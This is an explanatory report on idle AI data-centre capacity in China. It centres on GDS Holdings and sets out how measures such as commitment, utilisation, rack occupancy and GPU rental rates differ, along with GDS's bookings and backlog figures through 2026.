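# GDS Holdings and the debate over idle AI data-centre capacity in China

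## What data centres sell and what "idle" can mean

A data centre is a building that supplies computers with floor space, electricity, cooling and network connections. An AI computing centre (*zhisuan zhongxin*, often translated as "smart" or "intelligent" computing centre) is a data centre built around AI processors, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs). Construction of these centres boomed in China after ChatGPT launched in 2022, and by early 2025 journalists were reporting that many of the new buildings stood empty. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) reports that Caiwei Chen of MIT Technology Review cited Chinese news outlets for the claim that up to 80% of the newly built computing resources were unused. But a few months earlier William Huang, the chairman of GDS Holdings, one of China's largest independent data-centre operators, had told investors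 that the "accelerated move-in trend continued" in China, according to the company's *Announcement of the Third Quarter 2024 Results* (2024).

Both statements can be true because a data centre sells several things, often through several companies, and one of those things can go unsold while another sells well.

### The layers of the business

The bottom layer is the powered hall, which includes the computer rooms, the electricity supply with its backups, and the cooling. The hall contains racks, which are tall steel cabinets that hold the servers and their processors. Time on the processors is a separate product. The top layer is the work the processors do, such as building a model or answering a user's question. A big cloud company can own everything from the building upwards. In other cases, one company owns the hall, another owns the servers, and a third pays to run its model on them.

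Colocation is the business of renting out space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own servers and chips. It is GDS's main business, according to GDS Holdings' *Form 20-F*, its 2024 annual report to the US securities regulator. Most of its cloud and internet customers pay a fixed price per square metre or per kilowatt for the right to use a hall, plus a charge for the electricity they consume. Banks and large enterprises mostly pay per rack, with power included up to a limit. The fixed part of the bill does not depend on how hard the chips work, so if an internet company on the first kind of contract switches off half its servers, it still owes the full fixed fee and GDS loses only the electricity charge for those servers.

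In GPU rental, the operator buys and installs the processors and charges customers to use them. For *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a report on putting AI computing infrastructure to use, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (中国信息通信研究院) surveyed prices at telecom carriers, local state-owned platforms and private suppliers. It found that they usually quote large training jobs per server per month and smaller jobs per processor-hour. In its summary of Chen's article, the technology news site TechSpot called leasing GPUs to businesses for training "a core strategy for the latest generation of data centers". GDS does not rent out GPUs. When a colocation customer asks it to provide computing equipment, GDS sells the machines to the customer.

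The label "data centre" does not show whether a company houses clients' servers or leases servers out. China's telecommunications catalogue, which sets the licence categories, covers both under a single "internet data centre" business.

The two businesses also expose their operators to different losses. If a hall goes unsold, the company that built it bears the loss. GDS explains in its *Announcement of the Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) that depreciation begins as soon as a data centre enters service, while a new one usually takes several years to reach high utilisation. The risk is greatest in a speculative build, a data centre built before any customer has signed for it.

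A hall can cost the operator money even after a customer has signed for it. GDS does not usually charge for reserving space before the contract's service period begins. The customer then moves in over a period that is typically 6 to 24 months for the largest customers and 3 to 12 months for banks and enterprises. During that period it pays for what it uses, subject to a minimum that typically rises over time. Customers take about 12 months on average to become fully billable, according to *GDS Q3 2026*, a newsletter article on the company's latest results (Sean, 2026). GDS is paying part of this year's construction bills later, so its construction suppliers bear some of the cost of that wait.

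Once the tenant's servers are in place, the tenant bears the loss if they sit idle. A GPU rental company with its own building bears the cost of both the hall and the chips until customers rent the chips, which lose value much faster than the hall. After a customer has signed for the chips, the customer pays for any hours they sit idle.

### GDS Holdings

GDS started in 2001 as an IT service provider that helped banks and other firms recover from computer failures, using leased data centres. It began developing its own in 2009. The company is based in Shanghai and listed its shares on Nasdaq in 2016 and in Hong Kong in 2020. At the end of 2024 GDS had 926 customers, but cloud providers and large internet companies accounted for about 87% of the floor area under contract, and the two biggest customers for 48%. Most of this business comes from hyperscale customers, which are large cloud or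 internet companies that take whole halls or buildings.

GDS's data centres are mainly in what the industry calls Tier 1 markets, the areas in and around Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Guangzhou, where most demand for cloud services comes from. GDS also counts Hong Kong, Chengdu and Chongqing as Tier 1, along with sites on the outer edge of these regions. It usually looks for customers before construction starts and tries to sign a large one early, rather than building speculatively. At some sites it deliberately leaves space unsold for banks and enterprises, which tend to order only when a building is ready.

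GDS's overseas arm, now called DayOne, runs data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere in Asia. On 31 December 2024, DayOne sold new shares to outside investors, which cut GDS's stake from 52.7% to 35.6%, and GDS stopped including DayOne in its consolidated accounts. GDS's headline figures from before that date can therefore combine data centres in China and abroad, while later figures cover the business in China.

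### Training and inference

The type of AI work a customer does affects which buildings and chips the customer can use. Training creates a model from data, and inference runs the finished model to answer users.

Training a general-purpose model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) takes a cluster of about ten thousand high-end processors, according to the China Academy. Meta used about 16,000 Nvidia H100 processors to train the largest version of its LLaMA 3 model. The processors exchange results throughout the job, so several small centres usually work less well than one big cluster, although China Unicom, a state-owned carrier, kept more than 95% of a single cluster's efficiency in a trial across 300 kilometres. Distance from users hardly matters in training because nobody is waiting for an answer, so the work can be done wherever land and power are cheap.

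Smaller centres can adapt an existing model to a particular industry or run inference. Processors used for inference need plenty of memory and fast connections more than calculating speed, and their location matters more. The academy gives the usual limit on delay as 50 milliseconds for text chat and customer service, 100 for spoken conversation with robots and 200 for generating images and video. GDS's customers typically use its Tier 1 sites for work sensitive to such delays.

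A remote site with suitable chips and a good connection to its national computing hub can still serve some of this demand. Network delay between China's eight hubs, several of them far inland, is now mostly within 20 milliseconds, which leaves part of the 50-millisecond allowance for the computing itself.

### Six measures, one invented centre

Operators, officials and journalists measure how full a data centre is at different layers. The table below uses an invented data centre with invented numbers. It has 10,000 square metres of finished computer-room floor, room for 4,000 racks, and a 2,000-square-metre extension under construction. One tenant, a GPU rental company, owns all 8,000 AI processors in the building. The other tenants run ordinary cloud servers.

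| Measure | What it compares | Invented centre | Who bears the cost of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment rate | Floor under contract, as a share of finished floor | 9,200 of 10,000 m²: 92% | The hall's operator |
| Pre-commitment rate | Floor under contract, as a share of floor under construction | 1,600 of 2,000 m²: 80% | The hall's operator |
| Utilisation rate | Floor that customers occupy and pay for, as a share of finished floor | 7,400 of 10,000 m²: 74% | The hall's operator |
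| Rack occupancy | Racks with equipment in them, as a share of all racks | 2,800 of 4,000: 70% | The operator or the tenant, depending on the contract |
| Rental rate | Processors someone is paying for, as a share of processors installed | 1,600 of 8,000: 20% | The owner of the processors |
| Share of chip capacity in use | Calculations done, as a share of the theoretical maximum while the chip runs | 40% on the rented processors | Whoever is renting them |

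A salesman could call this building 92% full, an investor could call it 74% full, and a reporter who asked about the GPUs could write that only 20% were in use, and all three would be right. The two floor-area figures are realistic, since GDS reported a commitment rate of 92.1% and a utilisation rate of 73.6% for its data centres in China in September 2024.

Of the six, the commitment rate is the easiest to read too much into. GDS counts the whole floor area of a building, or of a construction phase, as finished once at least one computer room is ready for customers. Some of the rest may still need equipment, so GDS has not always made the full investment in empty space. The numerator is committed area, which GDS defines as area under customer agreements in force, but its table of the five largest customers also includes an undisclosed amount of space covered by non-binding agreements and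 letters of intent.

The utilisation rate can fall while business is going well. Suppose the invented centre's extension opens. The finished floor grows to 12,000 square metres and the contracted floor to 10,800, a commitment rate of 90%. Customers still occupy 7,400 square metres, so the utilisation rate drops from 74% to 62% although no tenant has left. The backlog, which is the area customers have contracted for but not yet occupied, stays at 3,400 square metres. GDS expects its utilisation rate to stay below its commitment rate as long as it keeps adding buildings and its large customers move in slowly.

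GDS counts floor area as "utilised" if it earns revenue, so a customer paying the contractual minimum for racks it has not filled could raise the utilisation rate. The effect is probably small, because GDS noted in its *Annual Report 2020* that most customers who were moving in used more than the minimum and paid accordingly. The rate does not measure chip use, so a hall of idle servers counts in full if the tenant pays its rent.

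Chinese officials tend to measure data-centre use by rack occupancy. Sixth Tone, an English-language magazine published in Shanghai, reported that the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, wanted at least 60% of the country's data centres "online" by the end of the year. That is apparently a loose rendering of a target for average rack occupancy. A rack counts as occupied when it has equipment in it, even if no one is using the equipment. At 70% occupancy, the invented centre would meet the target with four-fifths of its AI processors unrented, and a GPU rental company could raise the occupancy figure by installing more chips, even if no one rented them.

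The rental rate comes closest to what the press reports were about, but it is the hardest to find because GPU rental companies have no agreed way of publishing it. The China Academy cites a centre in the small city of Lichuan that passed an 80% "fill rate" three months after going online and another in Ningbo with a "compute usage rate" above 80%. It gives no formula for either, so the Lichuan figure could refer to racks or processors, and the Ningbo figure could refer to processors rented or processors running.

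Even a rented processor does far less than its specifications suggest. For training, engineers measure this with model FLOPS utilisation (MFU), which is the number of calculations that go into the model divided by the number the chip could in theory have done in the same time. Much of the shortfall arises because processors in a cluster have to wait for data from one another. The academy found that 40 to 50% counts as rather good in practice and that some operators exceed 50% under particular conditions, so an MFU of 40% does not indicate weak demand.

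If customers of the hypothetical centre train models around the clock on their 1,600 rented processors at 40% of theoretical output, they get 8% of the theoretical output of all 8,000 installed. If every processor were rented and used at the same rate, the figure would be 40%.

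## Unrented processors in speculative AI computing centres

Many of the empty AI computing centres in the press reports were built speculatively, and their owners had bought the processors as well as the buildings.

### The building boom

Construction took off in the spring of 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, as companies rushed to stockpile AI chips and build data centres to house them, according to Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*. Nobody knew who would use the chips. "Everyone prioritized buying cards," recalled Hong Rui, president of the computing start-up Turing New Intelligent Computing, in Wallstreetcn's *The Hidden World of China's Computing Power* (2025). In MIT Technology Review (2025), Caiwei Chen describes a property contractor, Xiao Li, who moved into AI infrastructure in 2023. Traders he knew were boasting about obtaining export-restricted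 Nvidia chips, and a single H100 could sell for 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on the black market.

The state was already encouraging data-centre construction before ChatGPT. In 2021 the National Development and Reform Commission announced Eastern Data Western Computing, the programme behind the country's eight computing hubs, and put its overall cost at up to 400 billion yuan. By June 2024 direct investment in the hubs had passed 43.5 billion yuan and had drawn in more than 200 billion yuan, according to *人工智能算力高质量发展评估体系报告* (2024), a joint report by the server maker Inspur and the China Academy. In October 2023 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and five other central bodies issued the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, which set a target of more than 300 exaflops of computing capacity by 2025, with AI computing making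 up 35%. (One exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second.) At least 14 provinces and cities published their own plans between March 2023 and May 2024.

Chen explains that local officials rise through regional postings, so they tend to favour large projects that show results quickly. Competition between governments also fuelled the overbuilding, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*.

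Companies with no background in computing also entered the market. Lianhua, best known for making the flavour enhancer MSG, ordered GPU servers and later cancelled 318 of them. Others were still entering in 2026. Hunan Huasheng, a textile maker that lost 49 million yuan in 2024, plans to buy 97.4% of Yixin Technology, which runs AI computing centres. A March 2026 filing by Huasheng's adviser, Western Securities, shows that Huasheng acknowledged having no ready staff or technical experience in the field, and that the Shanghai Stock Exchange asked it to justify the purchase.

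Developers announced more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024, and at least 150 of the new centres were running by the end of 2024, according to Chen, whose article does not mention GDS. Perhaps two-thirds of the announced projects had not opened by then, and any that had not been built had no idle processors. Wallstreetcn reports that more than 250 AI computing centres had been built or were under construction by mid-2024.

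### Where the 80% figure comes from

Chen attributes the figure of up to 80% unused to two Chinese outlets, Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr. She cites no survey and does not explain how either outlet measured it. 36Kr's December 2024 article relies on unnamed industry insiders, who put rental rates at 20 to 30%, and at about 10% in some centres.

The 80% figure probably comes from subtracting a 20% rental rate from 100%. But the same insiders' estimates give an idle share of 70% at the upper end of their range and 90% at the emptiest centres, so 80% is neither an average nor a maximum. Rental rates also exclude the processors that large companies buy for their own work. ByteDance alone ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, according to an estimate by the research firm Omdia, cited by Wallstreetcn.

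The subheading of TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* strengthened the original claim by dropping "up to" and putting the unused share of "new data center capacity" at 80%. The qualifier appears further down the page, but the subheading could lead a reader to think that four-fifths of the halls were empty.

The official 60% target that Sixth Tone mentioned alongside the unused centres is for overall rack occupancy (*zhengti shangjia lü*). The planning commission and three other agencies set it in July 2024 in an action plan for greener data centres, which calls for at least 60% by the end of 2025. Inspur and the China Academy put the national figure at 66.7% at the end of 2023, so by that estimate the country had passed the target before officials set it. Under the same plan, a city should not normally propose new clusters or large new sites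 if its data centres have been open for more than a year and overall rack occupancy is below 50%.

The discussion of unrented processors has also mixed in figures for chip use. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering put China's computing utilisation at only 30%. Wallstreetcn prints this next to a figure of 32 to 36% for OpenAI's training of GPT-4, which does not indicate a lack of customers. Inspur and the academy cite an average GPU utilisation of under 30% for conventionally run AI computing centres and 25% for Google's cloud, which would make China's chips about as busy as Google's.

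### What unrented processors cost

36Kr gives an example of a centre with 128 H100 servers that rent for 75,000 yuan each per month. Fully rented, they would bring in 128 × 75,000 × 12, or 115.2 million yuan a year. With only 20% rented, the centre earns 23 million yuan, against running costs of 50 million. To break even, it must rent out 50 ÷ 115.2, or about 43%, of its servers.

The table includes the 350 million yuan the investor has to recover, but not interest or tax. The last two rows use a rent of 180,000 yuan a month, which was roughly the earlier peak for an eight-GPU H100 server, according to Chen.

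| Rent per server per month (yuan) | Rental rate | Income per year (million yuan) | Left after running costs (million yuan) | Years to repay 350 million yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75,000 | 20% | 23.0 | −27.0 | Never |
| 75,000 | 43% | 50 | About 0 | Never |
| 75,000 | 60% | 69.1 | 19.1 | 18 |
| 75,000 | 87% | 100.2 | 50.2 | 7 |
| 180,000 | 20% | 55.3 | 5.3 | 66 |
| 180,000 | 60% | 165.9 | 115.9 | 3 |

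At the peak price, a centre could cover its running costs with fewer than one in five servers rented, and with 60% rented it would repay the investment in three years. An investor who expected that price to last did not need many customers. After the price fell, the same centre had to rent out more than twice as many servers to cover its running costs.

36Kr also quotes a payback period of "7 years or more". At a 60% rental rate, these numbers imply a payback period of 18 years, far longer than the chips will stay competitive. A seven-year payback would require a rental rate of about 87%. With 60% rented, it would require either a monthly rent of about 108,500 yuan or running costs of about 19 million yuan instead of 50 million.

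The 50 million yuan probably excludes depreciation. Data Center Knowledge's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (2024) cites an estimate by AI Technology Review, a Chinese trade outlet, that a centre with 1,250 servers could cost up to a billion yuan a year, mostly for power and depreciation. That is up to 800,000 yuan per server, about twice what 36Kr's example implies. Depreciating the 350 million yuan over seven years would add 50 million a year and make the two per-server estimates almost equal. The operator would then need to rent out about 87% of its servers to avoid an accounting loss, although it could pay its monthly bills at 43%.

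### Why customers stayed away

The vacancies began before the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released its R1 model, so the model did not cause them, although DeepSeek gets much of the blame. R1, which rivalled OpenAI's o1 at much lower training cost, came out on 20 January 2025. AI Technology Review was already complaining about idle servers and closed centres in late 2023, and 36Kr published rental rates for the centres a month before R1's release.

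The retreat from training also began earlier, in about June 2024 according to Hong, when the industry saw that more spending on pre-training (the first and most expensive stage of building a model) might not bring matching gains. Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the start-up 01.AI, said his company would stop pursuing the very largest models. Of 144 companies that registered with the internet regulator in 2024 to develop large language models, only 10% were still investing in large-scale training, Sixth Tone reported, citing the Economic Observer, a Chinese business newspaper.

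DeepSeek may have hastened this, but it also gave people a cheap model to run. In February 2025, S&P's Chinese ratings arm, 标普信评, argued in *DeepSeek R1 来了，点亮数据中心行业新机遇* that R1 would increase demand for data centres because an open, low-cost model would make it easier for other developers to enter the field. The later rise in inference demand fits this forecast.

Many centres were also too small for the work their owners intended. Hong recalls that some early ones bought machines suited to pre-training, but only a few dozen to a couple of hundred, far too few for the job. 36Kr's example has 1,024 processors, about a tenth of what a large general-purpose model needs. Such centres can adapt existing models. The China Academy estimates that this accounts for 90% of training cases, but pre-training uses 90 to 99% of the computing power. A small centre can therefore serve most customers and still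 leave most of its capacity unused.

Demand for inference did not take up the unrented capacity in 2024. Hong thinks this was because few applications were reliable enough for companies to use widely. Building a centre takes 12 to 24 months, so market conditions could change before a centre that a local government ordered during the 2023 rush opened.

The evidence for poor engineering is weaker. Liu Miao, a computing executive who started at IBM and whom Wallstreetcn quotes, said that 10 to 20% of newly installed AI equipment fails, which interrupts training every three hours. He added that a cluster of 1,000 processors stops about every 20 days. If processors fail independently, a cluster that stops every three hours would need about 160,000 processors, so the two figures can hardly describe the same kind of centre. Inspur and the academy describe a more ordinary problem, which is that most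 providers only rent out bare machines, and customers may find that their models do not suit the chips. This argument is plausible, although Inspur sells servers and so has an interest in it. Bad service can explain why a customer chooses a competitor better than it explains why so many centres were short of customers at once.

Remote sites suffered when training demand shrank, because the Eastern Data Western Computing programme had steered work that could tolerate delay to the west. Another common argument is that these sites are too far from users for inference. Yue Kun, a vice-president of Huawei, said that delay for inference should be within 5 to 10 milliseconds, according to Wallstreetcn. The academy allows 50 milliseconds for text chat, and reported network delays from Inner Mongolia are only 4.2 to 5.8 milliseconds, about the time a signal takes to travel to Beijing and back through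 optical fibre.

A delay of a few milliseconds can matter to a factory controller or a driverless car, but it matters little to someone using a chatbot, especially if the model reasons before answering. Such a model can occupy a machine for dozens of seconds, according to Ai Zhiyuan, who heads the inference company Qujing Technology. Latency alone therefore does not explain why a chatbot company would avoid data centres in Inner Mongolia.

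Some developers may not have cared much about customers. People in the industry told Chen that companies had used AI data centres to obtain subsidised energy, land or loans, but she doesn't say how many did so. Governments have also subsidised the customers. A new centre in Zhengzhou was reportedly giving free computing vouchers to local technology firms, according to Sixth Tone. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 50 million yuan a year for vouchers, according to Lian (2026) in *China Information News*. At 36Kr's price, that sum would rent about 55 H100 servers for a year. Hohhot has 125,000 petaflops of capacity (a petaflop is a thousandth of an exaflop), roughly equal to 15,000 such servers. Even if each voucher covers only part of a customer's bill, the scheme is too small to fill the city's centres.

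### Full and empty centres in 2025 and 2026

By November 2025 the China Academy, a state research institute, had said publicly that some centres were used much more than others, and that those led by local governments and state-owned platforms needed to do better. It urged officials to prevent a rush into duplicate projects and criticised the habit of putting construction ahead of operation. It did not say what share of processors was rented nationally.

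The city of Wuxi runs a platform, presented as a success story, that matches customers with spare processors, as a planned national scheduling network is meant to do across the country. The platform had gathered 20 computing centres, served 17 companies and closed deals worth 24 million yuan, about what 36Kr's single centre would earn in a year at a 20% rental rate. These figures hint that demand could be thin, but the Wuxi centres may have sold much more directly, so the comparison shows only how little business the platform had brought them.

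Some operators were filling more of their racks. At Yixin, the company the textile maker wants to buy, average rack occupancy rose from 37.6% in 2023 to 55.5% in 2024 and 66.3% in the first half of 2025, although this does not show how many processors customers were paying for. In the first quarter of 2026, net profit rose 821% at Litong Electronics and 343% at Xiechuang Data, two of the largest GPU rental companies, as Wang Yiming (2026) reported in the *Securities Times*. Wang attributes the boom in GPU rental to inference. Leading companies had begun investing in 2023, so some early investments paid off after two years or more. However, these profits grew from a low base, and both companies are market leaders rather than typical county-level centres.

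In June 2026 the computing cluster in Wuhu, a city in the Yangtze delta, was short of capacity. Hu Rong, who chairs a local state-owned company that invests in the cluster, told Wang Shiyu, Yang Ziqing and colleagues (2026) of the state broadcaster CCTV that only about 2% of the computing power on its platform, or about 1,000 petaflops, was free. A project manager had received requests for more than 10,000 petaflops that the site could not meet. Hu was answering a question about whether Wuhu should keep building, so she had a reason to stress the shortage.

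In the same month, Fang Lei, chairman of the computing provider 九章云极, said that high-performance computing was in short supply but that many ordinary customers left their rented chips idle. He told the *China Securities Journal* that most customers, apart from developers of foundation models, can rarely use more than 20% of their GPU capacity for a single line of business. He compared them to someone who hires a car for a month and drives it for two or three days. His company charges by the amount of computing used, at 18 yuan for an hour at 312 trillion calculations a second, so he has a commercial interest in this argument. If he is right, a centre can rent out all its processors while most of them are idle.

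Some computing parks were mostly unused during the 2026 boom. In July the Economic Observer reported parks with usage of under 50%, about 30% and under 20%. A general lack of demand cannot explain the low usage, because Wuhu had been turning customers away only a month earlier.

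## Contracted but unoccupied space at GDS and other operators

At the end of 2024, during the AI boom, paying customers occupied 74% of GDS's finished floor space in China, which left about 160,000 square metres empty. Customers had already signed for about 111,000 of those square metres, so only about 49,000 were unsold.

### GDS's account of the market in 2025

On an investor call in March 2025, William Huang said that the AI boom had begun with demand for training in remote places, but that demand for inference was now arriving in Tier 1 markets, where GDS has its sites. He credited DeepSeek with bringing that demand forward and said training was "not in our strategy" (MarketBeat, *GDS Q4 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*). In May he repeated that GDS had not pursued training customers in the previous couple of years (MarketBeat, *GDS Q1 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*).

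Huang also said that, to avoid paying for empty halls, GDS looked for orders that suited space it had already built or started, preferred customers who would move in quickly, and delayed spending until shortly before their move-in date. In line with this approach, GDS added 2.3 billion yuan to its planned 2025 investment of 2.5 billion after a customer signed for 152 megawatts of new capacity.

GDS had an interest in giving this account, because its roughly 900 megawatts of undeveloped capacity in and around Tier 1 markets would be worth more if AI demand moved there. Nobody mentioned the press reports about idle centres on either call. The closest question came in May, when Edison Lee of the investment bank Jefferies said he had heard that the government was restricting new AI data centres and preferred state-owned companies to build them. Huang replied that he understood the controls to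 be aimed mainly at state-owned investors, and that GDS already had energy quotas for most of its 900 megawatts.

In March, Huang described supply and demand in Tier 1 markets as "not balanced yet" and thought the market might turn around in about a year. He was also waiting for prices to improve, and GDS's monthly service revenue per square metre had fallen by 2.3% over the previous year. This suggests that there was still more space than demand, although he did not say so. He said other operators had plenty of space in Tier 1 markets, but most of it was too fragmented for AI customers. When an analyst asked about utilisation across the industry, he gave no figure.

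Huang was also cautious about chips, because a customer that cannot get processors has little use for a new data hall. GDS was willing to take orders for the next few quarters but would "wait and see" beyond that. In May he said customers were still working out their deployment plans, and he expected Chinese GPUs to catch up within 12 months if imports were disrupted.

### Separating signed space from unsold space

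GDS does not publish the split between signed and unsold empty space as a single figure, but its *Announcement of the First Quarter 2025 Results* (2025) contains the numbers needed to calculate it. At the end of December 2024, the company had 613,583 square metres in service, of which customers occupied 453,094. Customers had signed for 629,997 square metres in total, including space in buildings under construction. GDS was building another 102,691 square metres, of which 64.1% was pre-committed, so about 65,800 square metres of the contracts were for unfinished space.

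That leaves 629,997 − 65,800, or about 564,200 square metres, of finished floor space under contract. Subtracting the occupied area gives about 111,100 square metres that customers had signed for but not occupied, which matches the backlog of 110,000 that Huang gave on the March call. Unsold finished space was 613,583 − 564,200, or about 49,400 square metres, and GDS had a further 36,900 unsold square metres under construction.

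The table repeats the calculation for other quarters, in square metres.

| End of month | In service | Occupied | Signed but unoccupied | Unsold | Utilisation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 595,606 | 438,654 | 110,000 | 47,000 | 73.6% |
| December 2024 | 613,583 | 453,094 | 111,000 | 49,000 | 73.8% |
| March 2025 | 610,685 | 462,423 | 92,000 | 56,000 | 75.7% |
| June 2025 | 618,060 | 479,186 | 86,000 | 53,000 | 77.5% |
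| September 2025 | 653,762 | 486,607 | 117,000 | 50,000 | 74.4% |

In June 2026, about 91,000 square metres were signed but unoccupied and about 52,000 were unsold, based on GDS's second-quarter results. The unsold area, which includes the space GDS holds back for banks and enterprises, stayed close to 50,000 square metres throughout, while the signed but unoccupied area rose and fell as halls opened and customers moved in.

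Older GDS figures that include DayOne are not comparable with these. DayOne had 467 megawatts under contract at the end of 2024, most of it due to become available over the following two years. Adding that to the Chinese total would make the gap between contracted and occupied space look much larger. The September 2024 row therefore uses the China-only figures that GDS gave a year later.

Sales of data centres also affect the comparison. In March 2025 GDS sold a group of data centres to investors through asset-backed securities. These data centres had 12,403 square metres in service, of which customers occupied only 5,071, or 41%. If GDS had kept them, its utilisation rate that month would have been 75.0% instead of 75.7%, so the sale produced about a third of the quarter's improvement.

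### The 152-megawatt order

The new order came from an existing hyperscale customer in the first quarter of 2025. It covered about 40,000 square metres at two campuses, in Langfang near Beijing and Changshu near Shanghai, and Huang called it the company's largest single order in China. GDS had to deliver the data centres within six months, and the customer committed to moving in fully within the next six. Huang said that in previous years, going from an order to full use had typically taken two years or longer.

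Frank Louthan of the brokerage Raymond James asked whether the contract required this schedule or the customer just wanted to move quickly. Huang answered, "Yes, absolutely," which presumably meant the dates were binding. He also said that the order was driven by AI and carried no chip-supply risk.

GDS had put all the data centres for the order into service by the end of September 2025, according to GDS's *Announcement of the Third Quarter 2025 Results* (2025). This lowered its utilisation rate from 77.5% to 74.4% in one quarter, even though the occupied area grew by 7,421 square metres. Three things happened during the quarter:

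1. GDS opened 50,882 square metres of new space. With no change in occupied area, this would have cut the rate from 77.5% to 71.6%.
2. Customers moved into 23,291 square metres and left 1,254, which would have brought the rate back up to 74.9%.
3. GDS sold 15,181 square metres to a property investment trust listed in Shanghai. Customers occupied 96% of that space, so its departure lowered the average to 74.4%.

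The drop thus came mainly from new halls that already had a tenant, and unsold finished space fell slightly in the same quarter.

The customer's six months would have run out by about the end of March 2026. GDS's backlog of finished space fell from 117,000 square metres in September 2025 to 91,000 in June 2026, which is consistent with the customer moving in on time. But the figures cover the whole company, so they don't show whether it did. Huang had predicted in March 2025 that utilisation would reach the high 70s by the end of the year, but GDS reported 75.5%.

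### The recovery in bookings

GDS signed contracts for 49,000 square metres in 2024, about the same as in each of the previous two years. It signed for 41,256 in the first quarter of 2025 alone. The 152-megawatt order accounted for all but about 1,000 square metres of that, and GDS lost contracts for 11,378 square metres in the same quarter.

GDS booked 75,000 square metres, or 240 megawatts, of new capacity in the first nine months of 2025, and 65% of that year's bookings were related to AI, according to a summary of the *GDS Holdings Limited Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*. The 152-megawatt order made up 63% of the megawatts booked, so it could account for almost all of the AI share if GDS calculated that share by power. The company finished 2025 with its highest gross bookings and move-ins in five years, but much of the recovery in bookings came from a single customer.

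GDS signed orders for 470 megawatts in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and doubled its target for the year to one gigawatt, the Chinese technology outlet 光锥智能 (2026) reported in *订单跑在收入前，透过万国数据看数据中心的真相*. The company had also entered the market that Huang had said was not its target, developing sites for large-scale training in newer hubs such as Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, in addition to its Tier 1 sites for inference. It planned to invest more than 30 billion yuan over five years.

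Location therefore explains less about GDS in 2026 than it did in 2025, but the company was still signing customers before it finished buildings. Sean reports that GDS had 191,930 square metres under construction at the end of September 2026 and that customers had pre-committed to 91.3% of it, which left about 16,700 square metres without a customer. At the end of 2024, GDS was building about half as much but had more than twice as much unsold space under construction. Sean's figures are consistent with the company's earlier accounts, because his growth rate of 163.8% for space under construction implies the area GDS reported a year before.

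Utilisation reached 81.2% in the same quarter, but the chief financial officer expected it to fall back into the 70s. The likely reason, as in the autumn of 2025, is that new halls open about a year before they are full. 光锥智能 puts the time from order to revenue at 12 to 24 months and expects the main increase in revenue in the second half of 2027.

GDS expected to build about 12 billion yuan of data centres in 2026 and to pay about 8.5 billion of that in cash during the year. Record orders had not yet made its underlying business clearly profitable. In the third quarter it made a net loss of 5.5 million yuan attributable to ordinary shareholders on revenue of 3.18 billion yuan, up 10.1% from a year earlier, according to 中金在线's *万国数据-SW(09698.HK)第三季度归母净亏损为550万元 同比由盈转亏* (2026). It had made a profit of 712 million yuan a year earlier, but only because of a gain of about 1.37 billion, mainly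 from the sale to the property trust.

### VNET and Yixin

VNET, another large Chinese operator, had more empty capacity than GDS in proportion to its size. Sean reports that its wholesale business, which rents whole halls or buildings to large customers, had 1,127 megawatts in service at the end of September 2026, of which customers were using 797. That left 330 megawatts unused and put utilisation at 71%, compared with 81% at GDS, though the comparison is rough because VNET measures power and GDS measures floor area. The VNET figures also do not show how much of the unused capacity customers had signed for, so they cannot establish whether VNET was mainly waiting for tenants to arrive or had trouble finding them.

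Yixin, which operates AI computing centres, had an average rack occupancy of 66.3% in the first half of 2025. This was also lower than GDS's utilisation rate of 77.5% that June, although the two measures differ. A data-centre company can be growing while a quarter or more of its capacity is empty, so the amount of empty capacity alone is a poor measure of demand.

### How reliable the contracts are

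A signed contract is better evidence of demand than uncontracted space, but customers can still cancel it. In the first quarter of 2025 GDS lost contracts covering 11,378 square metres, while customers moved out of only 4,287 square metres. The difference suggests that customers gave up about 7,000 square metres they had never occupied, unless GDS recorded some contract terminations and the matching departures in different quarters. That would be about 6% of the backlog at the start of the year. The same calculation for the third quarter gives only about 1,900 square metres. Cancellations were therefore probably small relative to the backlog, but they can reduce it without any tenants moving in.

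The investors who bought the group of data centres in March 2025 treated signed space as worth less than occupied space. Customers had contracts for about 83% of the floor space but occupied only 41%. GDS received 583 million yuan at first, net of what it reinvested, and would receive about 700 million more if the sites met occupancy targets. More than half of its net proceeds therefore depended on customers moving in. The sites sold to the property trust were almost full, and GDS received about 2.25 billion yuan when that sale closed.

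Delays are a more common risk than cancellations. If a customer postpones the start of its service period, GDS still has to pay for the hall. In 2025 Huang responded by choosing orders with short, binding schedules and longer contracts. This reduces the risk but gives a few large customers more influence over GDS's results. Its two biggest customers already held almost half of the contracted floor space before the 152-megawatt order. If one of them cut its AI budget or could not get enough chips, move-ins could slow at several sites at once.

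Even when tenants move in on time, GDS's figures do not measure how much they use their processors. A customer that agrees to fill 152 megawatts of halls within six months probably has equipment to put in them, and Huang said that chip supply was not a risk for that order. But neither he nor the analysts discussed how heavily the customer would use the equipment. Floor area and power also do not convert directly into a number of AI chips, because Huang expected inference customers to install GPUs alongside ordinary processors.

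## What idle capacity says about China's usable AI compute

GDS reports floor area and megawatts, officials report exaflops, and outside analysts count chips. Converting between these units always requires an assumption, and a poor one can make the result wrong by half.

### From square metres to chips

Floor area is a poor guide to power, even within one company and one year. GDS's 152-megawatt order covered about 40,000 square metres, or 3.8 kilowatts per square metre. The rest of its bookings in the first nine months of 2025 totalled 88 megawatts on about 35,000 square metres, or 2.5 kilowatts per square metre.

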